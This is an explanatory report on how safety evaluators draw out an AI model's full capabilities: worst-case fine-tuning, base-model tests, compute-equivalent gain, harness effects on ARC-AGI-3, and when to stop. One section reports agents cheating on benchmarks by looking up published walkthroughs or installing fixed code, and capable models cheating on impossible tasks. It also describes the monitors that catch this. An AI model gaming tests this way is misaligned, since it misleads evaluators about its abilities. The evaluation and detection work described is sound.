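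Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss, but they compared it with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba without fine-tuning those models or giving them the same tools, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. This error would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't undermine the conclusion that releasing gpt-oss added little to the existing risk.

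The claim that an attacker could not push gpt-oss to High capability is harder to support. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning, and only briefly tried fine-tuning on examples and different agent software for cybersecurity. Someone may later find a better method, or connect the model to better tools. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, and outsiders can't easily check it because the paper, for safety reasons, describes the training only in outline. Still, the study is much better evidence than the released model's refusal rate.

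Wallace and colleagues also checked whether roughly halving the amount of text from several biological datasets in pretraining, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, had an effect. They found no effect when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities and was trained without this reduction. O'Brien and colleagues removed relevant documents much more thoroughly and brought their models' scores down to chance, so removing only part of the material may achieve little.

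### Testing the base model as well

A helpful-only version doesn't refuse, but post-training may have suppressed its abilities in other ways. Some people concerned with AI safety have therefore proposed that developers also run their tests on the base model, which hasn't learned to refuse or to behave like an assistant.

If a developer trained a chess model to give people a close game but penalised it whenever it won, the finished model would lose to most opponents, and a simple test would rate it much lower than the base model. But it would still need to be very good at chess to keep losing narrowly to players of every standard.

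Critics of the proposal reply that this is unlike most post-training. Companies want their models to be good at programming, mathematics and working as agents, so they train for these abilities instead of suppressing them. Base models are likely to do worse at long, open-ended tasks, as GPT-4's base version did in METR's tests. Refusal is a more serious problem in areas such as cybercrime, but a small amount of fine-tuning will probably remove it. On this view, a helpful-only model is a better test subject than a base model, because it keeps the skills that post-training added. (Training a model to help with anything at all carries some risk of its own, which worries some supporters of base-model tests.)

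The chess example also shows a limit of the proposal. Learning to lose narrowly might make the model a better player, so that its hidden ability exceeds the base model's. Testing the base model would then show that post-training had hidden some ability, but would underestimate how much.

Base models also need their own elicitation methods, such as writing chess problems as game records instead of conversational questions. The right two-token opening nearly doubled the Olmo base model's score on MATH-500, so a low score from a base model is weak evidence that it lacks an ability. A high score is more useful, especially if the post-trained model fails the same test, which suggests that post-training hid or damaged the ability.

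The critics seem right about programming and agentic work. Base-model tests are more promising for abilities such as calibration and making unpredictable choices, where post-training has other aims or rewards a single best answer. These tests would take a developer little extra work, since it already has the checkpoint, but outsiders may not know which base model a product came from. METR (2024) left GPT-4 Turbo out of its comparison because the model was probably built on a different base from the original GPT-4.

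### Measuring improvements in training compute

Ten more points on a mathematics test may represent a much larger improvement than ten more on a vocabulary test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such improvements on one scale by asking how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. They call this the compute-equivalent gain,

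CEG = C′ / C

where C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that matches the improved score without the enhancement. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, or 55% when it can use a calculator. If its developer would need five times as much training compute to reach 55% without the calculator, the calculator's CEG is 5.

Davidson and colleagues looked for published results in which a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it, because they did not train any models. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. They estimated that GPT-3 used 20 times as much training compute, so Toolformer's tools gave a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of more than 20 on those questions.

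| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per answer, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | More than 9 on many tests | 10 |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 200 |
| InstructGPT's post-training | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 1 |

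Most of the enhancements studied had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5, meaning they improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. Many had a CEG above 20. Any fine-tuning involved typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

The enormous CEG for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, shows how much the measure depends on the test. If ten times as much training compute raises a score by 10 points, a 7-point improvement has a CEG of 10^0.7, or about 5. If it raises the score by only 2 points, the same improvement has a CEG of 10^3.5, or about 3,200. A huge CEG may therefore mean only that extra pretraining hardly helps with that task. CEG also doesn't distinguish between revealing an existing ability, as solved examples may do, and adding a new one, as a calculator does.

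These estimates are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since built many of the enhancements into their models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to write long chains of thought, browse the web and run Python, so asking it to think step by step should add much less than it did for a model from 2022. The estimates still explain why evaluators worry about elicitation, because they show that a cheap change can improve a model as much as a far more expensive training run. UK AISI also cites research that found elicitation to be equivalent to using 5 to 20 times as much training compute.

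### One model, two harnesses

A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results for OpenAI's newest model with two harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and memory during a test.

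ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features designed by OpenAI, one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and one that condenses long histories to fit the model's input. The table shows Astra's scores on the games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
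|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best Standard result by 34 points. Oddly, with the Standard harness it scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

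OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect, found two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history grew beyond 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

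ARC Prize treats Astra's 62.7% as the score to use for fair comparisons because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to remember. If each company's model used its own memory features, differences in scores might come from those features instead of the models. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games without such help.

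OpenAI objects that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that customers use them that way. Testing models under the same conditions can therefore put some at a greater disadvantage than others. No single rule suits even all of OpenAI's models. For gpt-oss, OpenAI advises developers to remove the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, which is nearly the opposite of its advice for GPT-5.6 Sol.

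The Standard harness is better for ranking models, though its rankings may partly reflect how well each model performs after losing its earlier reasoning. For a safety evaluator assessing what Astra can do, the 99.9% result is more relevant because the features are available to OpenAI's customers. The Standard result understated Astra's ability by at least 37 points, and closing this elicitation gap required no change to the model's weights.

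Mixing the two kinds of result is a common mistake. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had done so itself. Astra's lead is 92 points in that comparison but 55 points in the Standard results.

### Crediting the model with too much

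Evaluators who work hard to raise a score can also credit the model with things it didn't do. ARC Prize tested Astra with a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run programs. Astra wrote maze solvers, search algorithms and tools for tracking the state of a game. ARC Prize regards these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people who played the games had no such help. An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could do should probably count the tools anyway, because an attacker would have a computer.

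Repeated attempts can inflate a score even more, especially if the agent is told whether each submission is right and can stop as soon as it succeeds. METR points out that some published agents, including Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), rely on making several submissions and getting feedback on each, which METR's own tasks didn't allow. Davidson and colleagues credit LATS with a CEG of more than 10 on programming problems, and some of that gain may come from the extra attempts. Whether the extra attempts should count depends on the use, since someone with only one chance to carry out a plan gets no such feedback.

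An agent with internet access may also find the answers online. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own test records and found that agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, for instance by looking up published walkthroughs. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, agents cheated in at least 0.1% of runs by looking at or installing newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix.

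These shares are small, but the effect can be larger elsewhere. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, cites a case in which blocking a website that hosted many benchmarks lowered a model's performance by about 15%. It also cites an experiment in which researchers made standard tasks impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. If more capable models do cheat more, progress from one generation of models to the next could look faster than it is.

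To catch such cases, CAISI has several language models read the record of each run. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the models became more reliable reviewers when also given the intended solution. UK AISI also uses an automated monitor and treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

Stricter test conditions can make a model score below its real ability, because agents also use the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation. CAISI now runs programming tests offline but allows agents in cybersecurity tests to install software and visit approved sites. It has also loosened an overly broad rule on a test of exploiting known software flaws. The rule had forbidden models to look up any further information, although human specialists would normally download the program's source code and inspect it. CAISI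 now permits this but still forbids looking up analyses of the flaw.

Developers may have a motive to dismiss a model's successes, because a low score on a dangerous task can make the model easier to release. METR therefore says that evaluators need specific evidence of memorisation, such as long passages copied from a known solution, before they exclude a surprisingly high score. They should change and rerun a task that looks too easy only if they find a clear bug, or if people also find the task significantly easier than they did originally.

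### Deciding when to stop

On the development tasks, METR tells evaluators to keep going until they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. They may stop sooner if they have addressed the five most important causes of failure and new ones keep appearing. After the final test, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR's standard is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" do better. Evaluators don't have to rule out that someone who tried a hundred strategies would find one that worked.

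A second team can check that declaration by trying to beat the score. The evaluators can also run their whole procedure on a password-locked model and see whether they recover its unlocked performance.

When a model's score stops rising under one method, a different method may still improve it. Wallace and colleagues found that taking the most common of several answers didn't help on two biology tests, although fine-tuning substantially improved many biology scores. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from high to maximum added 8 points, bringing its score to about 63%. A tester who varied only the effort might have taken that as Astra's limit, but changing what the model could remember raised the score to nearly 100%.

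Evaluators may also run out of time. METR could not confidently put an upper limit on the abilities of OpenAI's o1 models after about ten days of access in 2024, because small changes to its agent software were still raising the scores and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Evaluators can also elicit only the abilities they think to test. People outside OpenAI discovered only after o3's release how well it could identify where photographs were taken.

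Because better methods may turn up later, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which means taking precautions before a model's measured abilities reach the level considered dangerous. METR offers a scale on which one could apply such a buffer. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take people, with each level covering times four times as long as the one before. Adding up the model's success rates across the levels gives a number L, which converts to a time horizon in hours:

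H = 4^L / 60

A model with L = 2.7 has a horizon of about 42 minutes. If better elicitation raised its success rate by 10 percentage points at each of five levels, L would be 3.2 and the horizon would double to 84 minutes. In 2024, METR thought that a model with a measured horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. METR meant this limit to be very conservative, so it may already allow for some improvement from better elicitation. If it doesn't, an evaluator who expects the horizon to double should treat any measured horizon above 30 minutes as over the limit.
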